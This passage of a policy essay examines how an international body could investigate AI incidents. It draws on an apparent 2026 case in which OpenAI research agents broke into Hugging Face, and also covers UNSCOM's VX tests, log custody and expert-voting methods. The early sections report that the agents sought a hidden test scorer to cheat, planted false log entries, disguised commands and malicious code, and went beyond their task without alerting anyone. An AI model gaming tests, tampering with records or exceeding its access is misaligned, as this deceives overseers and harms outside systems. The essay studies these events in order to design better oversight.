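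The outside team agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned, and whether they hid what they were doing. The questions covered events from 26 June to 13 July, but not how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR had argued that a full investigation should look into such causes, and acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

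OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the outside report. Wijk and colleagues said that, except where they noted otherwise, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

### Checking for missing records

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the team about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion. This was a sensible way to find important transcripts, but the team could not tell what the search had missed.

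To test how complete the transcripts were, the team drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board, which was a separate record, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

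OpenAI then supplied many more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The team drew a new sample of 100 messages and found the exact action that produced 93. For six others, they found an agent that had probably written the message or the script that produced it. They concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. If the inquiry had ended after the two days originally planned, the team would have seen only a minority of the evidence.

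An incident body could use the same test whenever two sets of records should agree, and the test would work even better if different parties held the two sets. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI supplied both sets. It copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the board, but they could not rule it out.

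### Using an AI model to read the evidence

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the team gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model overlooked data, invented differences between two sets of transcripts and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description. The team saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

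Hugging Face had trouble using commercial models because it needed to enter real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead used GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from a Chinese developer, on its own computers. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials outside the company.

An incident body should have at least two unrelated models ready before it needs them, and use them on the same records. In a dispute between the United States and China, it would help if the models came from different countries. People would still have to read the passages the finding depended on.

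### What the agents were trying to do

Hugging Face and OpenAI both described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, which treated the whole intrusion as an effort to get those answers. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the reconstruction, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

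Wijk and colleagues agreed that the agents were cheating but disagreed about what the agents hoped to find. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. Their recorded reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached in the wrong way. They therefore looked for information about the scorer. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

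The team's figures are less decisive than this account. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, so most showed both. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The team did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

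The outside account is still probably better on this point. Hugging Face could see what the agents took but had far less evidence of why they wanted it. OpenAI also had the agents' reasoning, but its report describes the motive only briefly. The difference would hardly matter to State B's generals, since in both versions the agents were pursuing a test score and no person was directing the attack. It matters more to an engineer, who might otherwise try to prevent a repeat by hiding the answers better.

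A finding that the agents meant no harm would also be incomplete. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. None tried to alert a person.

### Where the reports conflict

The reports differ more seriously on tampering. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate the record of agents' actions, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI had given them. In one, an agent appeared to run a harmless command but actually ran a different one.

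The false entries the outside team found were small, obvious tests, and the team saw no case of an agent going back to erase earlier entries. OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs, or only that kind of erasure. The outside team did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so nobody reconciled the two statements. An incident body should make its investigators exchange drafts and explain such conflicts before the Council reads their findings.

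Only OpenAI examined the causes in training. It found that one of the training runs behind its research model had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, and that the agents probed off-limits systems more often as training went on. It also found that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. This is good evidence that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating.

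OpenAI also claims that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but no outsider tested it, so the company most affected by the answer is the only source on whether the attack could happen again.

Wijk and colleagues knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They said this had influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. One investigator saved a stronger judgment, that the attack was "a major warning shot", for a personal essay in Planned Obsolescence. Any body that depends on voluntary access will face the same temptation to soften its criticism.

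### The nerve agent on Iraq's missile fragments

Chemical weapons inspectors faced many of these problems in 1998. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) oversaw the destruction of Iraq's banned weapons. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Iraq admitted making nearly four tons of the nerve agent VX but denied ever loading it into missile warheads.

Before meeting Iraqi officials in February 1998, an international team of UNSCOM experts spent a week preparing in Bahrain, with access to everything the commission had on VX, including interviews, sampling reports and information from governments. The team wrote a commentary on Iraq's claims and a list of open questions, then took both to ten sessions in Baghdad (UNSCOM, 1998).

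On 24 June UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, told the Security Council that an American laboratory had found VX and a chemical used to stabilise it on warhead fragments. Iraq said American scientists had fabricated the evidence. In July a team of 15 experts left Iraq with 80 more fragments for testing, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Iraq And UNSCOM Wait for Final VX Verdict* (1998). A British minister told Parliament that the American laboratory was accredited under the Chemical Weapons Convention and that accredited laboratories in France and Switzerland would examine the new fragments (Hansard, 1998).

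The new results did not settle the matter:

| Laboratory | Samples | Nerve agent | Decontamination chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, first tests | Fragments removed earlier in 1998 | VX and stabiliser | Not the main finding |
| American, later tests | Fragments from 20 warheads | None | Breakdown products in five samples |
| French | 40 other fragments from the same 20 warheads | One sample with a breakdown product of VX, sarin or a similar agent | Breakdown products |
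| Swiss | The same 40 fragments as the French | None | Breakdown products |

In September, reporters asked the Pentagon about the failure to confirm the original result. Its spokesman said the United States stood behind its findings, according to the US Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1998).

The French and Swiss laboratories never tested the fragments on which the Americans had found VX, so their results did not really contradict the American finding. Nerve agents break down, and the residue is unlikely to be spread evenly over a shattered warhead, so one clean fragment does not show that another was clean. For the same reason, the later tests could not answer Iraq's charge of fabrication. The French and Swiss tested the same fragments as each other, and their only important disagreement concerned one sample.

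### How the experts handled the conflict

Experts from the three countries met at the UN in late October. They accepted all three sets of results as valid, rather than voting on which laboratory was right, and compared them with Iraq's declaration that the warheads had contained only alcohols. A nerve agent's breakdown product conflicted with that declaration, and so did the decontamination chemicals that all three laboratories had found. The experts recommended asking Iraq to explain both.

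This handled the disagreement well, because the experts could agree that Iraq's account did not fit the evidence even though they disagreed about whether every laboratory had confirmed VX. Similarly, a panel investigating an AI incident might agree that the company's published account was wrong even if it could not determine the agent's motive.

Others drew stronger conclusions. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Concludes Iraq Lied About Nerve Gas Arsenal* reported the result as proof that Iraq had lied. A source told the news agency IPS (1998) that Iraq would not have needed to decontaminate warheads that had never held a compound like VX. It is reasonable to infer from the cleaning that the warheads had held a nerve agent, but Iraq would have had just as much reason to clean them if that agent was sarin.

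In 1999 it emerged that UNSCOM had left a tiny amount of VX among the test chemicals in its Baghdad laboratory. Russian officials hinted that inspectors might have used it to fabricate evidence, the Jamestown Foundation reported. There was an innocent reason to have it, since laboratories need known samples to calibrate their instruments. But the inspectors could answer the hint only by showing where every fragment had been and who could have touched it.

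### Split samples, designated laboratories and chain of custody

Chemical weapons inspectors have three standard protections against such disputes. They split a sample into sealed portions, so that several laboratories can test the same material and the inspected country can keep some. They send portions to designated laboratories, which must keep passing tests on samples with known contents. They maintain a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held the sample and every time someone opened a seal.

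Logs are easier to share among laboratories than metal fragments because every copy can be identical. An investigator can calculate a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and each laboratory can check that its copy produces the same hash. If UNSCOM could have made identical copies of its first fragments, which were the important evidence, all three laboratories would have tested them.

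The custody of logs is harder because a hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the hash was calculated, not that the file was accurate before then. OpenAI's agents created false entries while the log was still recording. A better system would write the log somewhere the agent cannot access and send a hash to an independent party every few minutes. Investigators could then detect later changes, though they would still need State B's network traces to check the original entries. The body should collect both sides' records under seal before showing either side the other's, so that neither can alter its own records to match.

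Model weights are harder to share among laboratories. A company will not give copies of its most valuable product to laboratories in three countries, and every copy of a dangerous model is a risk. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind about 95% of the agents. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented Wijk and colleagues from running the model they were investigating. The body could ask the developer to keep a sealed copy and let teams from different countries test it in turn on the company's premises.

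Those teams would also need the original settings. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary customers use. A company could therefore demonstrate the same weights under different settings and truthfully report no intrusion. Even under the original settings, a model may act differently each time, so the teams could report how often the freight agent repeated the intrusion in 100 trials but could not replay the incident itself.

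Designated laboratories are the most workable arrangement to adapt for AI incidents. An incident body could give each government safety institute a set of transcripts from an incident whose cause is known, with some records missing and a few false entries planted, and check what the institute finds. The test would also show which AI models are reliable enough to help read the transcripts.

### Secret military systems

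If the agent belonged to State A's army, State A's government would control the system, the logs and the people who might have given the order. It would refuse to send copies of the system or logs abroad, and State B would not believe a summary.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a partial answer called managed access. A country can cover sensitive equipment during an inspection, but it must make a reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors' concern another way. For an AI system, State A's officers could search the log while the experts watched and show them only the entries from around 01:40. This would reveal very little of the system, but the experts would still need a reason to believe the log was genuine.

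In peacetime, State A's army could send the body a hash of its logs every hour without revealing their contents. If the army altered the logs after an incident, they would no longer match the hashes. It could still record false entries from the start, but it would have to do so before knowing when an incident would occur. The army could also submit a hash of each model it put into service, which would stop it from later passing off a better-behaved version as the original.

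Armies might reject even this, because it would commit them to producing a log later or explaining why they would not. The experts would then have only State B's traces and whatever other governments chose to share. This evidence might show that an automated system entered the network, and perhaps that it came from State A. It would be very unlikely to show whether an officer had ordered the system to enter, and the body should tell the Council that.

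## Combining individual judgments into one finding

Suppose nine experts have examined the logs, the freight agent's instructions and State B's network records. They now have to tell the Council whether the agent acted without orders, and they disagree. The way the body combines their views can change its answer even if no expert changes their mind.

### Nine votes

Assume that each expert judges correctly with probability 0.7 and that they make their mistakes independently. If the agent did act without orders, the chance that all nine say so is 0.7⁹, or about 0.04. The chance that exactly eight say so is 9 × 0.7⁸ × 0.3, or about 0.16, because any of the nine could be the one who gets it wrong. In general, the chance of exactly k correct votes is

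C(9, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k experts out of nine. Adding up the chances for five to nine votes gives 0.90 for a simple majority. If someone did order the intrusion, each expert wrongly says that nobody did with probability 0.3, so swapping 0.7 and 0.3 gives the chance of a false finding.

| Votes needed to find that nobody gave an order | Chance of the finding if it is true | Chance of the finding if it is false |
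|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 7 of 9 | 0.46 | 0.004 |
| 9 of 9 | 0.04 | 0.00002 |

Under a simple majority rule, the experts wrongly clear State A one time in ten. Requiring seven votes cuts this to about one time in 230, but the experts then fail to reach a correct finding more than half the time. Requiring unanimity almost rules out a false finding, but the experts then miss 96% of the true ones.

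The best threshold for a finding depends on which mistake would do more harm. If the Council wrongly finds that an incident was an accident, it may leave a real attacker alone, and if it fails to identify a real accident, State B's generals may go on treating it as an attack. Weighing these harms is a political judgment, so the Council should set the threshold in advance.

Governments could easily misread a failed vote. Suppose the two answers looked equally likely beforehand and the experts fall short of seven votes. The chance that the agent acted alone is still 0.54/(0.54 + 0.996), or about 35%. Under a unanimity rule, the chance is 49%, so a failed vote is almost no evidence either way. State B might nevertheless announce that the experts had refused to clear State A.

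State B could also gain from the wording of the question. Doubt counts against State A if seven experts must agree that nobody gave an order, but protects it if seven must agree that somebody did. A fairer rule would require seven votes for either answer, and otherwise the experts would report that they could not determine whether anyone gave an order. When the agent did act alone, this rule gives the right answer 46% of the time, the wrong one 0.4% of the time, and no answer otherwise.

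In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if every member of such a group is right more often than wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable with each pair of members added and approaches certainty. This is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each expert is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three experts, 90% with nine and about 97% with 21. But if each expert is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because false log entries fool most people who read them, the majority of nine is right just 27% of the time, and adding experts lowers that further.

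### Shared mistakes

The weakest assumption here is that the experts judge independently. They will read the same logs, probably with help from the same AI model, and many will have trained in the same few places.

Let r be the average correlation between two experts' errors, where 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they always go wrong together. If one vote has variance v, the average of n votes has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, while the average of m independent votes has variance v/m. Setting these equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

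m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine experts whose errors correlate at r = 0.3 are equivalent to 9/3.4, or about 2.6, independent experts. A hundred would be equivalent to only 3.3, and adding more could never raise the figure above 1/r. Reducing r to 0.1 would raise the figure for the original nine to 5. A body with money for more experts would therefore do better to spend it on a separate source of evidence.

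There is good evidence that experts err together. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) reprints results from a 2018 study in which 20 ice-sheet specialists estimated 16 quantities whose true values the organisers could check. For two of those quantities, all 20 specialists gave middle estimates that were too low.

Shared error weakens unanimous votes the most as evidence. Suppose that 30% of the time a single source, such as one convincing log entry, determines all nine votes, and that the source is right 70% of the time. The rest of the time the experts judge independently, each with the same 70% accuracy. The correlation is again 0.3, but the chance of a false unanimous finding is now about 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, compared with 0.00002 if the experts always judged independently. A 9–0 vote is only 2.6 times as likely when the finding is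 true as when it is false. For an 8–1 vote the ratio is 377, because the dissent rules out a single source having determined all nine votes.

*When Consensus Acquits* applies similar reasoning to courts that may have been captured. An honest court and a captured one look nearly the same when they are unanimous, so the best rule is to acquit when every judge votes to convict. The paper's example of a court with this rule is the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea. An incident body should not reject unanimous findings, since experts also agree when the evidence is overwhelming, and a government that had bought the panel could tell one member to dissent. But after a unanimous vote, the chair should ask each expert which single record would change their mind if it proved false. If all nine name the same record, the finding is only as reliable as that record.

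### When governments must permit the text

Suppose that five governments must each agree before the finding goes to the Council, and that each independently agrees with probability 0.8. All five agree with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If all fifteen members of the Security Council had to agree, the probability would be about 0.035. Because this example assumes that governments decide without regard to the evidence, these probabilities stay the same even when the experts are certain.

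The chances of passing each stage multiply, so a true finding that needs approval from seven of nine experts and then from five governments passes about 15% of the time. Since the governments in this model ignore the evidence, their refusal gives no information about what the agent did.

Real governments do not decide independently. Allies tend to accept the same texts, so five allies would agree more often than the model predicts. The officers of the Military Staff Committee accepted 25 of 41 articles outright. Five independent delegations would match that rate if each accepted an article about 91% of the time. Governments also give some weight to evidence, but this does not always help them agree, because State A is more likely to object as the case against it gets stronger.

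### Voting strategically

The discussion so far has assumed that experts vote for what they believe. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that under a unanimity rule, even honest people who want the right answer may have reason not to.

An expert may read the logs as suggesting that someone ordered the intrusion. If a finding that nobody did must be unanimous, her vote matters only when the other eight have all voted for it, because otherwise the finding fails anyway. If those eight voted honestly, their readings all contradict hers, and the odds that she is wrong are (7/3)⁷, or about 377 to 1. She should therefore vote with them.

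If everyone reasoned like this, a unanimous vote would mean nothing, and she could no longer rely on the other eight. In the model, experts therefore vote against their own evidence only some of the time. With nine experts who think both answers equally likely at the start and both errors equally bad, those whose evidence favours the finding always vote for it, and those whose evidence goes against it still vote for it about 77% of the time. Compared with honest voting, this raises the chance of reaching a true finding from 0.04 to 0.52, but it also raises the chance of reaching a false one from 0.00002 to 0.20. A simple majority with honest votes does better on both counts.

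In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested this in a laboratory. Groups of three or six people had to decide which of two jars the experimenters had picked at random. One jar held seven red balls and three blue, and the other held three red and seven blue. Each person privately drew one ball, whose color indicated the right jar 70% of the time, and then voted. Some groups needed a majority to "convict" and others needed a unanimous vote.

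Many people did vote strategically. Among those whose ball pointed to innocence, the theory predicts that 31% will vote to convict in unanimous groups of three, and 65% in groups of six. The actual figures were about 36% and 48%. The theory is fairly close for individual votes but fails for group decisions. It predicts that unanimous groups of six will convict wrongly more often than majority groups, but Guarnaschelli and colleagues found fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity. Since all six have to vote to convict, a modest difference in individual behaviour has a large effect. The chance of a wrongful conviction is 0.19 if 65% of those whose ball pointed to innocence vote to convict, but only about 0.07 if 48% do.

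Some groups also took a non-binding poll before the real vote, and most people reported their ball truthfully. Real experts would also talk before voting. In *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000), Peter Coughlan added communication and mistrials to the theory, so that the jury must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict. A vote then also matters when the other eight all want to acquit, and an insincere vote to convict would prevent a correct verdict. If the members weigh the two errors in roughly the same way, honest voting makes sense again. This is another reason for an incident body to require the same number of votes for either answer. Feddersen was still doubtful about unanimity, and told Chen that it seems to promote discussion less well than some people thought (*Judging the Jury Vote*, 2002).

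All these results assume that the members want the right answer. If State A's appointee wants a particular answer instead, a majority or seven-vote rule stops him from blocking the finding alone. He can still lie in the discussion, so the experts should write down their own views before they hear anyone else's.

### The premises and the conclusion

Whether State A is responsible depends on two questions: did an official give the company an instruction, and did that instruction cover entering State B's network? If both answers are yes, the state is responsible. Suppose three experts vote as follows.

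| | Was there an instruction? | Did it cover the intrusion? | Is State A responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Expert 3 thinks no instruction existed, but that the one State B alleges would have covered the intrusion if it were real. Each expert is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. With three premises, every expert can reject the conclusion even though a majority accepts each premise. Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges.

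Changing the voting rule will not remove this problem entirely. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) proved that no procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of collective judgments while meeting three conditions: it accepts any combination of views that the members could rationally hold, gives every member equal weight, and decides every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

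A group can avoid this conflict by giving up one of these conditions. It could discuss the case until the members' views line up along a single scale, though there is no guarantee that they will. It could let the chair decide whenever the results conflict, but State B would accept this only if it trusted the chair. The most practical option is to treat the questions differently, with the experts voting only on the premises and the conclusion following logically from those votes.

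Whether experts vote on the premises or on the conclusion also affects accuracy. Suppose nine experts each judge each premise correctly with probability 0.7, and their errors are independent. If both premises are true, majority votes on the premises lead to the correct finding, that State A is responsible, with probability 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81. If the experts vote only on the conclusion, each accepts both premises with probability 0.49, so the majority finds State A responsible just 48% of the time. If only one premise is true, voting on the premises produces a false accusation 9% of the time, compared with 2% for voting on the conclusion. State A therefore has reason to prefer a vote on the conclusion, which is less likely to go against it in both cases.

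The seven-vote threshold also happens to prevent contradictions here. List and Pettit report that, with k connected questions, a body stays consistent if it accepts only answers that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. For three questions and nine experts, that means at least seven votes. At most two experts can reject each accepted answer, so at most six can reject any of the three, and at least three accept them all. Since those experts hold every view the body adopts, the body cannot contradict itself unless they do. It may still leave some questions unanswered.

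Voting on premises gives a member with a stake a way to manipulate the finding. An expert who wants to protect State A can vote no on whichever premise looks weaker, even if he believes it. He can also argue about which questions count as premises, and List and Pettit note that there is no neutral test for this. The body should therefore settle the list of premises before its members see the evidence, and require a written reason for each vote.

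### Pooling probabilities

Votes don't record how sure each expert is. An expert who thinks it 51% likely that nobody gave an order casts the same vote as one who thinks it 99% likely. The body could instead ask each expert for a probability and combine the numbers.

The simplest way to combine the judgments is to average them, which also avoids the contradiction over state responsibility. If each yes in the table becomes 100% and each no becomes 0%, the average is 67% for each premise and 33% for the conclusion. These averages are consistent, and the Council can see from them that the doubt is about whether both premises hold at once.

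Averaging can be too cautious. If nine experts start at 50% and each reaches 70% from separate evidence, the correct combined figure is above 99.9%. If they all reach 70% by reading the same log, the combined figure should stay at 70%. A computer given only the percentages cannot distinguish these cases. In a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, the winning team made its averages more accurate by giving more weight to forecasters with good records and moving the averages further from 50%. This worked across hundreds of questions on which many people had different information, conditions that may not hold for nine experts with one set of logs.

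A panel can instead average the logarithms of the odds, which gives more influence to confident experts but also to dishonest ones. Suppose eight experts say 60% and State A's or State B's appointee says 0.1%. The plain average falls to 53%, while the log-odds average falls to 40%. A single answer of exactly zero would bring the log-odds result to zero, so this method gives every member a veto. The median stays at 60% in both cases, which makes it a safer choice when members have a stake in the finding, although five members acting together could still control the median of nine.

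### Delphi rounds

The Delphi method lets experts learn from each other without a meeting. They answer a questionnaire privately, a facilitator sends round an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts may then revise their answers. This continues for a few rounds. Anonymity lets a junior engineer disagree with a famous professor, or a colonel with a general, without being identified.

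Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method for military questions in the 1950s. In an early trial they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. By the end, the highest was only about twice the lowest. The final answers were never tested against a real attack, so the trial shows that a group can converge but not that its answers were accurate.

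Experiments with checkable answers are more encouraging. In a 2001 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of first answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Many of these studies used students and general knowledge questions, so the results may not apply to specialists in a crisis.

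Delphi depends heavily on the facilitator, who could slant the summary by leaving out an awkward argument. Members can also manipulate the result by refusing to change their estimates. If three experts have instructions to stay at 5% while the other six honestly revise towards the group, only those six will move. The facilitator should circulate every reason in full, keep the first-round answers, and show the Council both rounds. A large shift between rounds without new evidence would suggest that members had responded to pressure.

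### Weighting experts by their test scores

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that gives better judges more weight. Before the real questions, the experts answer about ten test questions from their own field, to which the organisers know or will soon learn the answers. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range with a 90% chance of containing the truth. Each expert is then scored on statistical accuracy, which measures whether the true values fall in and around the ranges as often as they should. A second score, informativeness, measures how narrow the ranges are, because an expert can always capture the truth with a uselessly wide one. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts with very poor accuracy may get none.

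In the 6,761 forecasts that Nane and Cooke studied, the true values fell at the very bottom or top of the experts' ranges, or outside them, far too often. Cooke wrote in *Resources* that good forecasting does not correlate with citations, status or prizes, so reputation is a poor guide to which experts will forecast well.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested the method on 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 questions. They compared three ways of making a single prediction. The simplest averaged the experts' median estimates. The second combined their full probability distributions with equal weights and took the median of the result. The third did the same with weights based on test scores.

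One of the questions shows why the crude average can fail. The 48 experts estimated how many of the 11,277 raw ground beef samples that inspectors tested in 2016 were positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. A few very high guesses raised the average of the middle estimates to 533, while both combined distributions came close to 200. Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges can be even worse. If one expert thinks that between 0 and 1 other networks are at risk and another thinks between 10 and 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both consider wrong. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, warns that extreme errors may be so common among experts that adding more experts does not stabilize the average.

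Across all the questions, the error of the crude average was typically 1.65 times that of the weighted method and 1.46 times that of equal weights. Cooke and colleagues describe these as improvements of 65% and 46%, which correspond to reductions in error of about 39% and 32%. Most of the gain therefore came from asking experts for full ranges and combining them properly. The weights added a smaller gain, since the error with equal weights was about 1.13 times that of the weighted method.

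The case for weights is stronger when the score covers the whole range and not only the middle estimate. Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and checked them on the rest. The weighted combination had a better overall score than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. Its statistical accuracy was slightly lower, but its ranges were much narrower. The researchers also shuffled answers among the members of each panel and found that luck could not explain the differences between experts. Cooke invented the method, so an independent test on AI questions would be valuable before any government relied on it.

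An incident body could build its test from staged incidents with known causes, like the planted transcripts that would test designated laboratories. The method suits quantities, such as how many networks the agent could reach within a week, better than yes-or-no questions such as the question of orders. Other scores exist for yes-or-no questions, but a forecaster can score well on them with probabilities that shouldn't be taken literally. Nane and Cooke imagine two forecasters who each give 1,000 chances of rain. For the first, it rains on exactly 5% of the days he called 5%, 15% of the days he called 15%, and so on. The second separates wet days from dry ones almost perfectly, but it rains on only 1% of the days she called 45%. She gets a much better Brier score, a standard measure, although a Council that took her 45% literally would be badly misled.

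States would also try to manipulate the weights. Whoever writes the test questions could favour experts who know American models or Chinese ones, or leak the answers. An expert can also do well on old incidents and then slant his answer when his own country is the suspect. The weights worked best in the studies where one expert received all the weight, but State B would not accept a finding that rested entirely on an engineer from State A, however well he had scored. In a dispute between governments, it would probably be better to use equal weights with full ranges, and to use the test to train the experts and exclude very poor judges.

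### Putting the result into words

A Council will usually read descriptions of risk in words before it sees numbers, and people can agree on the words while disagreeing about the risk. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to write it, thought this meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to the phrase, what odds they had in mind, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

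Many bodies now define the terms in their confidence scales, but the definitions differ. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66% for the IPCC, and 55% to 80% in the standard for American intelligence agencies. An expert from each background could sign the same sentence about the freight agent and mean different things, and translating it into six UN languages would leave more room for confusion.

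The scale should also separate the probability from the quality of the evidence behind it. "70% likely" could come from complete logs that contain mixed evidence, or from a guess made without logs. The Council should treat these differently, because in the second case one more record could move the figure to 10% or 95%. The IPCC rates its confidence separately from any probability, based on the amount of evidence and the agreement among experts.

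Members with a stake will bargain over wording, because changing "probably" to "possibly" can seem like a small concession. They have less room to bargain if the experts settle the probability before anyone drafts the sentence and the matching word is taken from a published scale. For the freight agent, the text might read: "It is likely (about 75%; individual estimates 55% to 90%) that nobody ordered the intrusion. Confidence is low, because the experts have not seen the company's internal messages."

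## What happens when members disagree

Suppose seven of the nine experts conclude that nobody ordered the freight agent into State B's network, while the other two think someone probably did. The body's procedure affects what the Council learns from them.

| Procedure | What the Council would receive | What would be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus, and no report without it | A note that the experts met and did not agree | Everything, including the points all nine accepted |
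| Consensus on a text that members soften until nobody objects | "The records are consistent with activity by an automated system" | Whether anyone thinks there was an order |
| Majority finding with recorded dissent | Seven experts' finding, and two experts' reasons for rejecting it | Very little, unless readers skip the dissent |
| Divided advice that a named official resolves | The official's decision | The experts' reasons, unless someone publishes them |

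The best recent evidence on consensus comes from two UN groups, one on cyber security and one on autonomous weapons. Both negotiate rules rather than investigate incidents, so, as with the officers of 1947, evidence could settle few of their disputes. But they still show what happens to a text when every member can block it, a problem that an incident body working by consensus would share.

### No report: the cyber experts of 2017

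The UN convened five Groups of Governmental Experts on cyber security between 2004 and 2017. They grew from 15 member countries to 25 and always included the five permanent members of the Security Council, according to Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017). In 2013 the experts agreed that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace. According to a summary by CFR, an American foreign policy institute, they agreed on several peacetime norms in 2015. Two of these norms are that states should help other countries investigate cyberattacks and that states are responsible for actions that originate from their territory. State B could have cited both when asking State A for help with the freight agent.

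ESIL's *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* traces the 2017 UN group's failure to paragraph 34 of its draft, which dealt with self-defence, the laws of war and countermeasures (normally unlawful steps that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law). The American expert, Michele Markoff, wanted the report to state clearly how these rules apply. In *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group* (2017), she said that those who refused must believe their states were free to act in cyberspace "with no limits or constraints on their actions".

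The other side gave different reasons. The Cuban representative feared that the draft would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. The Russian envoy, Andrei Krutskikh, said Russia considered any use of force inadmissible, online or offline. *Back to Square One?*, from the NATO-linked cyber defence centre CCDCOE, reports both explanations.

Just Security argued that by 2017 no international lawyer could deny that these rules apply online, so the objectors must have been politically motivated. That is probably right about the law, but the objectors also had a practical concern. A text confirming that states may answer a cyberattack with force helps the countries that are best at tracing attacks, or most willing to claim they have. A government that cannot check such claims has some reason to resist the text even if it accepts the law behind it.

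The chair, the German diplomat Karsten Geier, kept the group open and circulated a revised text in July, but The Cipher Brief reports that this failed too. UNIDIR's *ICTs in the context of international peace and security* (2023) notes that the group published only a procedural report. Markoff said the members had reached common understandings on voluntary norms and on confidence-building measures between states, but that their work had been "in vain". Because of the dispute over one paragraph, the General Assembly did not receive the agreed paragraphs either, and so learned less than readers of the rival texts of 1947 had.

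The damage was not permanent. In 2018 the General Assembly set up two new groups. Russia had proposed one open to every member state, and the United States had proposed one of 25 experts. Both reached consensus in 2021. The 25 experts accepted a reference to the laws of war once the text also stated that those laws apply only in armed conflict. A later working group adopted a final report in July 2025 that opened the way to a permanent UN mechanism, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*. A four-year delay is acceptable for a paragraph of legal text, but State B's convoys needed a finding sooner.

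### A diluted text: autonomous weapons

Unlike the cyber group, the Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons adopted a report, on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its 2023 mandate, restated in UNODA's *Final report* (2025), was to formulate by consensus the elements of an instrument without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding.

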